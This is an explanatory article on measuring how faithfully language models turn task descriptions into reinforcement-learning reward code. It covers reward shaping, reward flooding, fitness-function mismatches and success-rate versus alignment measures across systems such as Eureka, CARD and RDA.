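# Measuring how faithfully language models turn task descriptions into reward code

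## What is reward code, and what would make it faithful to a task description?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Reward code is the program that computes the reward. Until recently, engineers wrote nearly all such code by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% rated their own rewards as sub-optimal. The paper presents a system, also called Eureka, in which a large language model writes the reward code, starting from a description of the task in ordinary English. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents another such system.

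Language models can also act as the reward by scoring behaviour directly. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate use from writing reward functions. Reward code has the advantage of being readable. But it can run without error and train a robot that scores well while doing something the designer didn't intend.

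### Rewards, returns and a small example

Time in a reinforcement learning problem runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the positions of nearby objects), takes an action, and receives a reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. One recorded run, from start to end, is a trajectory or rollout. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

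G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting favours early reward and keeps the sum finite when a run has no fixed end.

With a sparse reward, the agent is rewarded only when it completes the task. A sparse reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an agent that begins by moving at random may never complete the task and so never receive a reward. A dense reward is given at many steps along the way. The function below is a dense reward for a robot that has to open a cabinet, with distances in metres and the door's angle in degrees.

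```python
def reward(hand, handle, door_angle):
    near = -distance(hand, handle)
    opening = door_angle / 90
    done = 5.0 if door_angle >= 80 else 0.0
    return 0.2 * near + opening + done
```

The three middle lines each compute a reward term. The term `near` is 0 when the hand is at the handle and falls as the hand moves away. `opening` grows from 0 when the door is closed to 1 when it is open 90 degrees, and `done` is a bonus of 5 once the door is open 80 degrees or more. The last line adds them up, with a weight of 0.2 on `near` so that reaching for the handle matters less than opening the door.

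This reasonable-looking function has a serious fault if the simulator ends the run as soon as the door reaches 80 degrees. A robot that holds the door at 79 degrees receives 79/90, or 0.88, at every step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, those rewards add up to about 88. Pushing the door one degree further ends the run with a single reward of 5.9. A policy that maximises return will therefore stop just short of opening the cabinet.

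### The reward generation problem

Ma and colleagues define the language model's job as an optimisation problem, adapting a 2010 definition by Singh and colleagues. The inputs are the environment's source code and a text description of the task. A fixed learning algorithm A turns any reward code R into a policy A(R), and a fitness function F scores each policy. The problem is to write the R that maximises F(A(R)). The reward designer can use F to score policies, but F itself may be a poor training reward, for instance because it is sparse.

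Under this definition, the quality of reward code depends only on the policy that A produces from it, so the same code may be good with one algorithm and bad with another. The definition also represents the designer's wishes only through F. For the cabinet, somebody has to write F, probably as a check on the door's angle, and the problem then excludes anything the designer wants that the check omits.

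*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) replaces F with a human standard, the "behavioral gap", which is the average discrepancy between the trained policy's rollouts and the behaviour the user intended. This is closer to what a designer cares about, but the discrepancy is an implicit human criterion that the paper's search for better rewards cannot evaluate directly. The search relies instead on a model that takes videos of the robot as input.

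### Three steps at which meaning can drop out

Between what a designer wants and what a robot does lie an instruction, a program and a training run.

An instruction can leave out part of the designer's intent. Xie and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a robot to open a cabinet without specifying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Either way opens the cabinet, but pulling the handle is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot. Nobody could infer that preference from the words alone, but a language model may supply it from general knowledge about cabinets. The function above does so weakly. It subtracts 0.02 per step when the hand is at the door's edge, 10 cm from the handle, and adds up to 1 per step for the door's angle. The standard has to be the intent rather than the instruction, because code can follow the instruction exactly and miss the intent,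 or come closer to the intent by adding what the instruction left out.

The step from instruction to code fails when the program doesn't express what the instruction says. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot told to trot forward, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. The robot may learn to pull itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag, and still earn a high reward for forward motion.

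Smaller errors are easy to overlook. Ma and colleagues print a reward function that their system wrote for a robot hand turning an object to a target orientation. The function adds a term for closeness to that orientation (weight 0.5) and a term for having a fingertip near the object (weight 0.3), then subtracts 0.2 times a term named `angular_velocity_penalty`. This term is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it. It equals 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so the penalty nearly disappears when the object spins fast.

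Even when the reward code is right, training can fail to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Xie and colleagues compare telling a robot to clean up the desk with telling it to pick up the items and put them in the drawer. The intent is the same, but the longer wording supplies intermediate goals, which makes the learning problem easier. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may also perform very differently when only the learning algorithm's settings change.

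Bad behaviour can look the same whether the reward code or the training caused it. If someone can produce the wanted behaviour, by remote control if necessary, comparing returns can show which was the cause. The code is wrong if it gives the robot's own behaviour a higher return than the wanted behaviour. This happened with the door at 79 degrees, where the training worked properly. If the wanted behaviour earns more, the code ranks the two correctly and the training failed to produce the better one.

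### Faithfulness as agreement in ranking

Faithfulness is the degree to which reward code ranks behaviours as the designer's intent would rank them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) call nearly the same idea reward alignment, the extent to which a reward function preserves a person's preferences. Any reward code, together with a discount factor, ranks trajectories from the same start by their return, highest first. Where outcomes vary by chance, it ranks behaviours by expected return.

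In their example, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher, so the reward function gets the order wrong even though its penalty for a crash is five times its reward for an arrival. The four options (safe journey, risky driving, parking, crash) make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, which gives a trajectory alignment coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and the full formula also corrects for ties.

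A definition of faithfulness based only on the best policy would be too lenient, because training often stops short of that policy. The agent's behavior then depends on how the reward code ranks mediocre policies.

Since only the ranking counts, very different programs can be equally faithful. Here are two rewards for the cabinet, in an environment where a run lasts until the door is open:

```python
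def reward_a(door_open):
    return 1.0 if door_open else 0.0

def reward_b(door_open):
    return -1.0
```

`reward_a` gives 1 at the step when the door opens. `reward_b` does not use the door's position and subtracts 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

| Door opens | Return under `reward_a` | Return under `reward_b` |
|---|---|---|
| at step 10 | 0.91 | −9.6 |
| at step 100 | 0.37 | −63.4 |
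| never | 0 | −100 |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, and the two orders would still match if any other policy were added, because the return under `reward_b` is always 99 times the return under `reward_a`, minus 100. The two functions are therefore equally faithful to the designer's intent, whatever it is, and neither distinguishes the handle from the door's edge.

The numerical distance between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move its values arbitrarily far without changing the ranking. A very small reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite order. The paper builds on a theorem that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies identically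 exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes: multiplying by a positive constant, redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, and potential-based shaping.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding extra reward to guide learning, and careless shaping changes the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported an experiment in which they rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen illustrates the fault with an example in which every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gives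 a net reward of 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats these two moves forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance safely. Every state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a guess at how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the new reward is

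r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move towards the goal earns a bonus, and a move away forfeits it. Over a whole trajectory nearly all of these additions cancel. The step into a state adds that state's potential, the step out subtracts it, and after discounting the two amounts are equal. For a run of T steps from state s₀ to state s_T, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first part approaches zero in an endless run. In a run that ends, it is zero if final states have a potential of zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. Every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds for any bounded Φ, even a bad guess. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that single steps around a loop may still earn positive shaping reward. The guarantee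 is that no policy can raise its total by looping.

Shaping fixes the cabinet function if the bonus of 5 is the only task reward and the door's angle becomes a potential, Φ = angle/90, with Φ = 0 once the run has ended. At 79 degrees, pushing on then gives 5 − 0.88 = 4.12, while holding still gives −0.0088 at every step, or −0.88 in total. Without shaping, the two choices would give 5 and 0, so shaping lowers both by 0.88 and finishing is still better by 5. Similarly, `reward_b` is `reward_a` multiplied by 99, plus shaping with a potential of 100 before the door opens and 0 afterwards.

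The theorem offers less protection for model-written rewards than it may seem to. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is certain to preserve the ranking of behaviours only if they share the same distribution of starting states. Shaping subtracts a different constant from the return of a run that begins with the door half open than from one that begins with it closed. Bahrpeyma also notes that a reward program from a language model usually replaces the task reward instead of supplementing it, so there is no original reward whose best policy the theorem could preserve. Equally faithful rewards can also differ in how easy they are to learn from. Klassen notes that a potential equal to the best return attainable from each state would make learning easy, while a poor potential preserves the ranking but may give little help.

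### What each kind of measurement can detect

Researchers measure the result in five main ways, which differ in the steps they cover.

| Measurement | Intent to instruction | Instruction to code | Code to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the code | No | Yes | Only from records of training |
| Success rate | Only what the check includes | Yes, mixed with training faults | Yes, mixed with coding faults |
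| Comparison with an expert's reward | Only what the expert wrote down | Yes | Only by training policies |
| Human preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people watch trained policies |
| Model judge watching the behaviour | Only what the judge guesses | Yes, mixed with training faults | Yes, mixed with coding faults |

A reader of the code could find the vanishing spin penalty without training anything. Training records can provide more evidence, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes diagnostics to flag misspecified rewards during refinement. Measuring a success rate, the share of runs that pass a fixed check, requires a trained policy, and a low rate can result from bad code or bad training. Skalse and colleagues object to judging a reward by the policy it produces for this reason, and because doing so takes a lot of computation. A high rate can also mislead, because a robot that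 wrenches the cabinet open by the door's edge passes any check on the door's angle. Comparing the reward with an expert's can avoid training if the comparison is between their two rankings, but it carries over anything the expert forgot.

People have the most direct access to intent, but the losses they can detect depend on what they compare. If they watch trained robots, they see the combined losses from all three steps and can't separate them. The trajectory alignment coefficient instead compares a person's ranking of a fixed set of trajectories with the reward code's ranking of the same set. This involves no training, so any disagreement is between intent and code.

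A vision-language model, which takes in images or video along with text, can stand in for the human viewer and may detect dragging hind legs that a speed check would miss. But it has to infer the designer's intent from the instruction, and it can misjudge even what the instruction states. Sadikoglu and colleagues had a panel of three such models rate robots from 1 to 5. The panel gave one method's robot 3.94 on the trotting task, although its trotting score, computed from the simulator's data, was zero.

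## What mistakes do language models make in reward code, and how are they found?

The easiest way to check reward code is to run it on made-up inputs and see whether it crashes. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens on twelve robot-arm tasks. The failure rate was 48% for Text2Reward, 17% for Eureka and 12% for CARD, the paper's own system. It was 6% for L2R, in which the language model only picks coefficients for reward terms that people have already programmed. Text2Reward's failures often involved undefined variables or code that ignored the required template. Text2Reward, Eureka and CARD all used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and code from current models probably crashes less often.

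Code that runs may still return the wrong kind of output. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, add unit tests that check the output's shape and type. They train 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, so a reward function must return one number per robot. A function that returned a single number might run without an error and give every robot the same reward.

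One system sends failed code back to the language model for repair. Sun and colleagues warn that the model may change the reward's logic while fixing the error, so their system, CARD, discards the failed program and requests a new one. Testing code on made-up inputs doesn't expose every crash. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), who built *Auto MC-Reward* for the video game Minecraft, found that some errors appear only while an agent is playing. Typical run-time errors include reading past the end of a list or looking up an entry that the code never created.

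None of these tests checks whether the reward serves its purpose. The cabinet function that rewards a robot for holding the door at 79 degrees would pass them all. In Cardenoso and Caarls's experiments, the rewards their system finally chose had passed the unit tests. On all five tasks, however, policies trained with these rewards performed worse on average over ten runs than policies trained with the simulator's original reward.

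### A second reading by a language model

The next check takes one more query to a language model. Li and colleagues require GPT-4 to write out its design as comments at the top of the reward code. GPT-4 is then prompted separately, as a critic, to compare the code with those comments, the requirements for the reward and information about the game. If the critic finds a problem, the model that wrote the code revises it, for up to three rounds of review.

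Reward functions that passed the critic still had serious faults, which appeared only when an agent trained on them. In a task to find diamonds underground, one function rewarded movement, so the agent moved back and forth to collect the reward. After a revision that favoured unvisited places, the agent kept dying in lava, because the penalty for losing health was not enough to teach it to keep away. The next version penalised lava in the agent's field of view, so the agent looked up or down to avoid seeing lava and stopped searching for diamonds. Limiting the camera angle solved the problem.

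In each case the code apparently did what its comments described, but the design was faulty. A critic that compares the code with its comments is unlikely to catch this, especially when the same model wrote the design. Li and colleagues found the faults by having GPT-4 analyse the last steps of failed trajectories.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the description of a reward function instead of its code. The system searches through dozens or hundreds of reward functions and uses the design ideas behind earlier ones to write new ones. Fixing a crash can change the code so that it no longer follows its original idea, and a wrong description would then mislead later attempts. Once a function runs, the language model therefore describes it again in fewer than four sentences. The new description doesn't correct a reward that is unfaithful to the task. Without this step, the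 score fell from 22.5 to 18.6 on a task where a robot hand turns an object, but only from 6.2 to 5.9 on one where a four-legged robot learns to run. These drops suggest that the original descriptions were wrong often enough to matter, though Gao and colleagues don't report how often.

RF-Agent also asks the model to imagine how an expert would perform the task, and to rate from −1 to 1 how closely the reward code matches what it imagined. This comes closer to testing faithfulness. Gao and colleagues use the rating mainly early in the search, when training scores are too close to zero to separate good candidates from bad ones, and reduce its weight as the search goes on.

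### Two common faults in code that runs

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* is the most detailed study of what goes wrong after reward code passes its execution tests. It covers nine tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and four robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote the reward functions from task descriptions. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, then trained an agent on each function, with 3,000 runs across the MiniGrid tasks. Most results are averages over ten random seeds, with a newly written function for each seed.

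Haiku's first reward functions gave erratic results. In the task DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded in 2.3% of runs. Adding Haiku's rewards raised this to 58.3%, but the standard deviation was 47 points, which is possible only if most functions worked almost always or almost never. On the smaller DoorKey-5×5, agents succeeded in 99.8% of runs with the goal reward alone, and adding Haiku's functions lowered this to 85.3%.

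Two faults account for most of the bad functions. In reward flooding, a bonus that the agent can collect at every step outweighs the reward for finishing the task. In the other, the model misunderstands the environment or its programming interface. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the documentation page for the task, lists action 0 as turning left, 1 as turning right, 2 as moving forward and 3 as picking something up. A function that treats these numbers as compass directions will run without errors but reward the wrong actions. Haiku also invented data fields. The functions printed in the study use a default value when a field is missing, so the agent would never receive a bonus that depended on an invented field, and no error message would reveal the mistake.

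To test whether these categories were recognisable, the study compared labels assigned independently by its authors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 49 functions that had been revised at least once. The authors assigned 23 to flooding and 17 to misunderstanding. The other 9 were rare or mixed cases, including one function whose bonuses were too small to help. When Claude named one of the two main faults, it agreed with the authors in 32 of 34 cases (94%). It found all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding, a recall of 0.65. Across all categories, it agreed on 35 of the 49 functions (71.4%).

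The main fault was misunderstanding in MiniGrid and flooding in the robot tasks. These results rely on the authors' own labels, which no independent person checked. The sample contains only functions that the procedure had already sent back for revision, so it can't show how common the faults are among all generated functions.

### Why flooding is hard to see in the code

Flooding may be harder to recognise because it depends on amounts. A bonus for each step can be harmless or ruinous depending on its size, the length of a run and the discount factor. In DoorKey-8×8, one of Haiku's functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of runs. Stripped to its essentials, such a function looks like this:

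```python
def reward(action, goal_reward):
    step_bonus = 0.02 if action == 2 else 0.0   # 2 means "forward"
    return goal_reward + step_bonus
```

The Farama Foundation page gives the reward for reaching the goal as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps). A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps, and an agent that never reaches the goal gets 0. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the maximum for the 8×8 grid as 640 steps.

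An agent that reaches the goal in 30 steps therefore earns 1 − 0.9 × 30/640 = 0.958. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the study used, this is worth 0.958 × 0.99²⁹ = 0.72 at the start of the run. If all 30 steps are forward, the bonuses add

0.02 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.52

An agent that moves forward for all 640 steps gets no goal reward, but its bonuses come to

0.02 × (1 − 0.99⁶⁴⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 2.00

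| Behaviour | Goal reward | Step bonuses | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 30 steps | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| Moves forward for 640 steps | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The successful run would actually score a little less, since it also includes turning and using the key. The full 2.00 requires a forward action at every step, which is possible if the code rewards the action even when a wall blocks it. An agent that walks in circles and spends a quarter of its steps turning still scores about 1.5. Any bonus above roughly 0.01 per step makes endless walking score higher than a 30-step success.

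Sun and colleagues' CARD includes a check that should in principle detect such a reversal without further training. CARD keeps trajectories from earlier training and computes the reward a revised function would have given each one. It accepts the revision if successful trajectories score higher than failed ones in enough comparisons, with the threshold set at 80%. Because failed runs usually last longer and so collect more reward, CARD divides each return by the number of steps. With this correction, the flooded function passes despite its fault, since the successful run scores 1.24/30 = 0.041 per step and the endless walk 2.00/640 = 0.003. But training maximises the total return, which is higher for the walk.

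### Warning signs in a short training run

Training an agent briefly can expose flooding, because the reward rises while the agent keeps failing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* trains an agent on each new function for 500 runs in MiniGrid, or 200 in MuJoCo, and records the success rate and the average total reward per run. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the function goes on to full training. Otherwise, the procedure checks for three patterns.

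| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Average reward above 0.5, success below 20% |
| Bonuses too weak | Average reward below 0.1, success below 10% |
| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement after more than 1,000 runs |

Haiku then receives its old code, the training figures, any warnings and a list of common faults, and rewrites the function. This happens up to three times. The flooded function would easily set off the first warning, because 640 steps forward add up to 12.8 before discounting. The plateau warning can't appear in these experiments, because the trial runs stop at 500.

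The study includes the code from one sequence of revisions on DoorKey-8×8. Haiku's first version gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. It also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key before the door was open, despite the prompt's instruction to give each bonus only once. The agent succeeded in 29% of the trial runs.

The holding bonus is a borderline case because it makes finishing the task worth more than keeping the key only if the agent is quick. For an agent that picks up the key at step 10, keeping it until time runs out is worth about 0.99 from that moment, while opening the door 10 steps later and reaching the goal after another 10 is worth about 1.1. If each stage takes 25 steps, finishing is worth only 0.97, so the agent does better by keeping the key. The function therefore ranks the two behaviours wrongly at the start of training, when agents are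 slow.

The final version dropped the holding bonus, and the agent reached a 99% success rate. According to the study, this version also tracks the agent's progress through each room to guide exploration. However, the printed code records the furthest position reached but never adds anything to the reward for it. This omission was not apparent from the high success rate, but re-describing the finished code, as Gao and colleagues do, might have exposed it.

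### How much do the warnings help?

Revision raised average success from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor, a harder task with three subgoals. To find out why revision helped, the study compared the full procedure with simpler ones.

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First attempt, trained 50% longer | 57.9% | 54.8% |
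| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision using training figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision using figures and the list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision using figures, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Neither longer training nor asking again explains the gains. The list of common faults seems to account for much of the improvement. On KeyCorridor, it raised success by 59 points compared with the training figures alone, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The warnings added 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but the 95% confidence intervals run from −1.8 to 30.3 and from −13.6 to 46.7, so they may have added nothing. The results also don't establish whether the full procedure works better than picking the best of three attempts. Telling a model in advance what usually goes wrong may therefore help about as much as detecting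 what went wrong in a particular program.

The KeyCorridor results are also too unreliable to support firm conclusions. The study ran its standard procedure on this task several times for different comparisons, with three to ten seeds, and the average success rates were 87%, 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. Removing text messages about events in the game raised the rate from 55% to 87%, possibly because some messages reported progress with irrelevant objects. Removing the plateau detector lowered the rate from 71% to 18%, even though the detector could never have fired.

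This last result also affects how to interpret the removal of the reward-hacking detector, after which success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. The authors infer that the detector had been raising false alarms and prompting Haiku to damage good reward functions. That comparison used three seeds per condition, as did the one with the idle plateau detector, so the rise could easily be noise. Their suspicion is still reasonable, because the prompt suggests one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for each subgoal. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door may therefore collect 0.6 while still missing the goal, which sets off the same warning as walking in circles even though the agent is making real progress.

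The detector's alarms were clearly false on the two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional runner) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). These tasks have no finish line, so the program recorded every run as a failure. Because average rewards were around 2,000 while success stayed at zero, the detector reported reward hacking in every round, and Haiku kept removing useful terms from the reward.

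The replacement detector compares the average return in the first and second halves of the trial run, and warns if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This ended the false alarms but brought no clear improvement in scores. On HalfCheetah, the agent scored 2,215 after revision and 2,190 with the first attempt. On Hopper, the agent scored 472 after revision. An agent trained there on the simulator's default reward for 1,600 runs, the same total as the original revision procedure used, reached 882. The new detector may also miss reward hacking. If it takes the return from the generated code, the return will rise when an agent exploits a flaw in that code, and the detector will give no warning.

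### Is the code or the training to blame?

To separate the effect of the reward code from that of chance in training, the study ran training on four tasks, using five reward functions per task and the same five random seeds for each function, or 25 combinations per task. The code matters most if results vary mainly between functions, and chance matters most if they vary mainly between seeds. The remaining variation includes cases where a function works with some seeds and fails with others.

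| Task | Share of variance from the reward function | From the training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

Only the estimate in the first row is reasonably precise, with a 95% interval of 66% to 100% for the reward function's share. The interval is 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor and 0% to 63% on Hopper.

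One short run on DoorKey-8×8 is therefore good evidence about the code, because a reward function that fails with one seed will probably fail with the others. On Hopper, a single bad run is weak evidence, so a designer who rewrites the reward in response may be correcting a fault that isn't there. Training every candidate with several seeds would help distinguish faulty code from an unlucky seed, but each seed adds another training run.

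The figures also depend on PPO and mainly on one small language model. A comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, using three seeds each on four tasks, suggested that their first attempts vary in quality too. The comparison was too small to show whether stronger models make fewer of these mistakes.

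## What does a high success rate show, and what does it hide?

Most systems that write reward code choose among candidate programs by training a policy on each one and scoring how well the policy does the task. On many tasks, the score is a success rate. Eureka set this pattern in 2023 and is still the standard comparison for newer systems.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka starts from the task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent observes. In simplified form, the search works like this:

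```python
best_code, best_score, feedback = None, float("-inf"), ""
for iteration in range(5):
    programs = [llm(task, environment, feedback) for _ in range(16)]
    policies = [train(program) for program in programs]
    scores = [F(policy) for policy in policies]
    top = scores.index(max(scores))
    feedback = programs[top] + training_statistics(policies[top])
    if scores[top] > best_score:
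        best_code, best_score = programs[top], scores[top]
```

GPT-4 writes 16 programs independently. Some crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Each working program trains one policy, which the fitness function F scores. GPT-4 then receives the best program, along with the values of every reward term and of F at regular intervals during its training.

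The prompt includes advice on reading these figures. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a term hardly changes during training, the agent isn't learning to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop the term. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times per task, producing up to 400 programs for each task.

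The statistics help because F alone doesn't show which term to change. When Ma and colleagues sent back only the values of F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. But GPT-4 never receives a picture of the robot, and the statistics for a robot that drags itself forward may look the same as those for one that walks well.

### The fitness function is also a human-written goal

Eureka treats the fitness function F as the ground truth. Ma and colleagues took their fitness functions from the benchmarks that supplied their 29 tasks, and they print each one beside the task description. The function and the description often differ in content.

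| Task | Description | Fitness function |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Open the cabinet door | Door position above 0.39 |
| Kettle | Hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour the water into the bucket | Spout less than 0.05 from the bucket |
| Cup | Hold and swing a two-handled cup with both hands | Cup's rotation within 0.785 radians (45 degrees) of the target |

A robot can pass the kettle check without pouring any water, and the cup check doesn't involve the hands. Two door tasks, one to open a closed door and the other to close an open one, use the same check, a handle distance below 0.5. If the simulator measures that distance in the same way for both, one check must contradict its task description. Reward code that followed that description would then score badly, and the search would replace it with code that rewarded the opposite.

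Ma and colleagues also used F as a reward, training policies directly on it as a baseline they call Sparse. A high score therefore shows only that the generated reward leads to behaviour that this human-written reward also favours.

### Selecting and evaluating with the same score

Eureka uses F first to choose the best program and then to report how good that program is. This creates two problems, and Ma and colleagues deal with one of them.

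A high success rate can partly reflect luck. The search trains only one policy per reward program, so the highest-scoring program may have won because of a lucky training run. Ma and colleagues therefore train five new policies on the final program and report their average. That average is still somewhat optimistic, because they take each policy's best result from ten checkpoints during training. A policy that succeeds halfway through and then deteriorates gets full credit, though the same rule applies to the human-written rewards.

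New training runs don't help with the second problem, which is that F may omit something the designer wants. Suppose that robots that open the cabinet by its handle succeed in 95% of runs, while robots that wrench the door open by its edge succeed in 100%. The search will choose a program that produces wrenching, and five new policies trained with it will also score 100%.

A larger search makes this more likely. One five-round search has 80 programs. If each independently had a 2% chance of leading to wrenching, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. In a real search, later programs are revisions of earlier winners, so a shortcut that wins one round can also spread to the next.

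Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of tasks, as measured by the fitness function F, which they acknowledge may not fully match human intent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) points out that defining a fitness function can be as hard as designing the reward, and assumes the search has no access to one. Cardenoso and Caarls have a language model derive the performance measures from the task description. This removes the human work, but the measures can then contain the same misreadings as the reward code.

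### Rating how the robot succeeded

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, measured success and behaviour separately. In their system, RDA, GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward terms for them. After training, GPT-5 examines images from three runs of each policy along with the values of the reward terms. It scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score. GPT-5 then takes the reward program with the highest average score in that round and revises it to correct the faults described in the explanations.

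The study compared RDA with a version of Eureka that also used GPT-5, and with the benchmarks' own dense and sparse rewards. It covered 12 ManiSkill tasks, in which a robot arm moves objects on a table, and 4 HumanoidBench tasks, in which a humanoid robot uses its whole body. RDA and Eureka each had five rounds, with four programs per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench. Every task used three random seeds.

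The study measured success with each benchmark's yes-or-no check. For the alignment rating, GPT-4.1 received the instruction and five videos of each policy, and rated each video four times from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct), giving 60 ratings per task across the three seeds. The study rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
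|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Human, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On HumanoidBench, Eureka's robots reached the goal more often, but GPT-4.1 judged that RDA's robots followed the instructions more closely. The results for single tasks show why the two measures rank the systems differently.

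| HumanoidBench task | RDA success | RDA alignment | Eureka success | Eureka alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Deliver a package | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Open a door and leave | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Basketball | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

RDA's perfect alignment rating on the basketball task is hard to believe, because its robots never scored a basket and the judge was told to give that rating only to runs that achieve every goal. Lee and colleagues report that RDA's rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it, so the judge was probably wrong. Without this task, RDA's lead in alignment shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14, and Eureka's lead in success shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. With three seeds per task, Eureka's 0.33 success rate on basketball may come from a single successful training run.

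The package task is therefore the best evidence that systems with similar success rates can behave differently. Both systems succeeded almost every time, but their alignment ratings were 0.67 and 0.29.

The comparison also has the same weakness as Eureka's use of F. RDA selects rewards using a vision-language model's rating of how well the robot follows the instruction, and the alignment rating is produced in a similar way. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 as the final judge to reduce this bias. But if both models overrate the same behaviour, RDA will select rewards that produce it and GPT-4.1 will rate it highly. On HumanoidBench, each system did better on the measure that resembled its own selection rule.

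### The package task

The humanoid has to move a box to a target about two metres away. In Lee and colleagues' fuller version of the instruction, it should walk to the box, place both hands behind it in firm contact, and push it smoothly while staying balanced. The benchmark's success check amounts to two lines:

```python
distance = norm(box_position[:2] - target_position[:2])
success = distance < 0.1
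```

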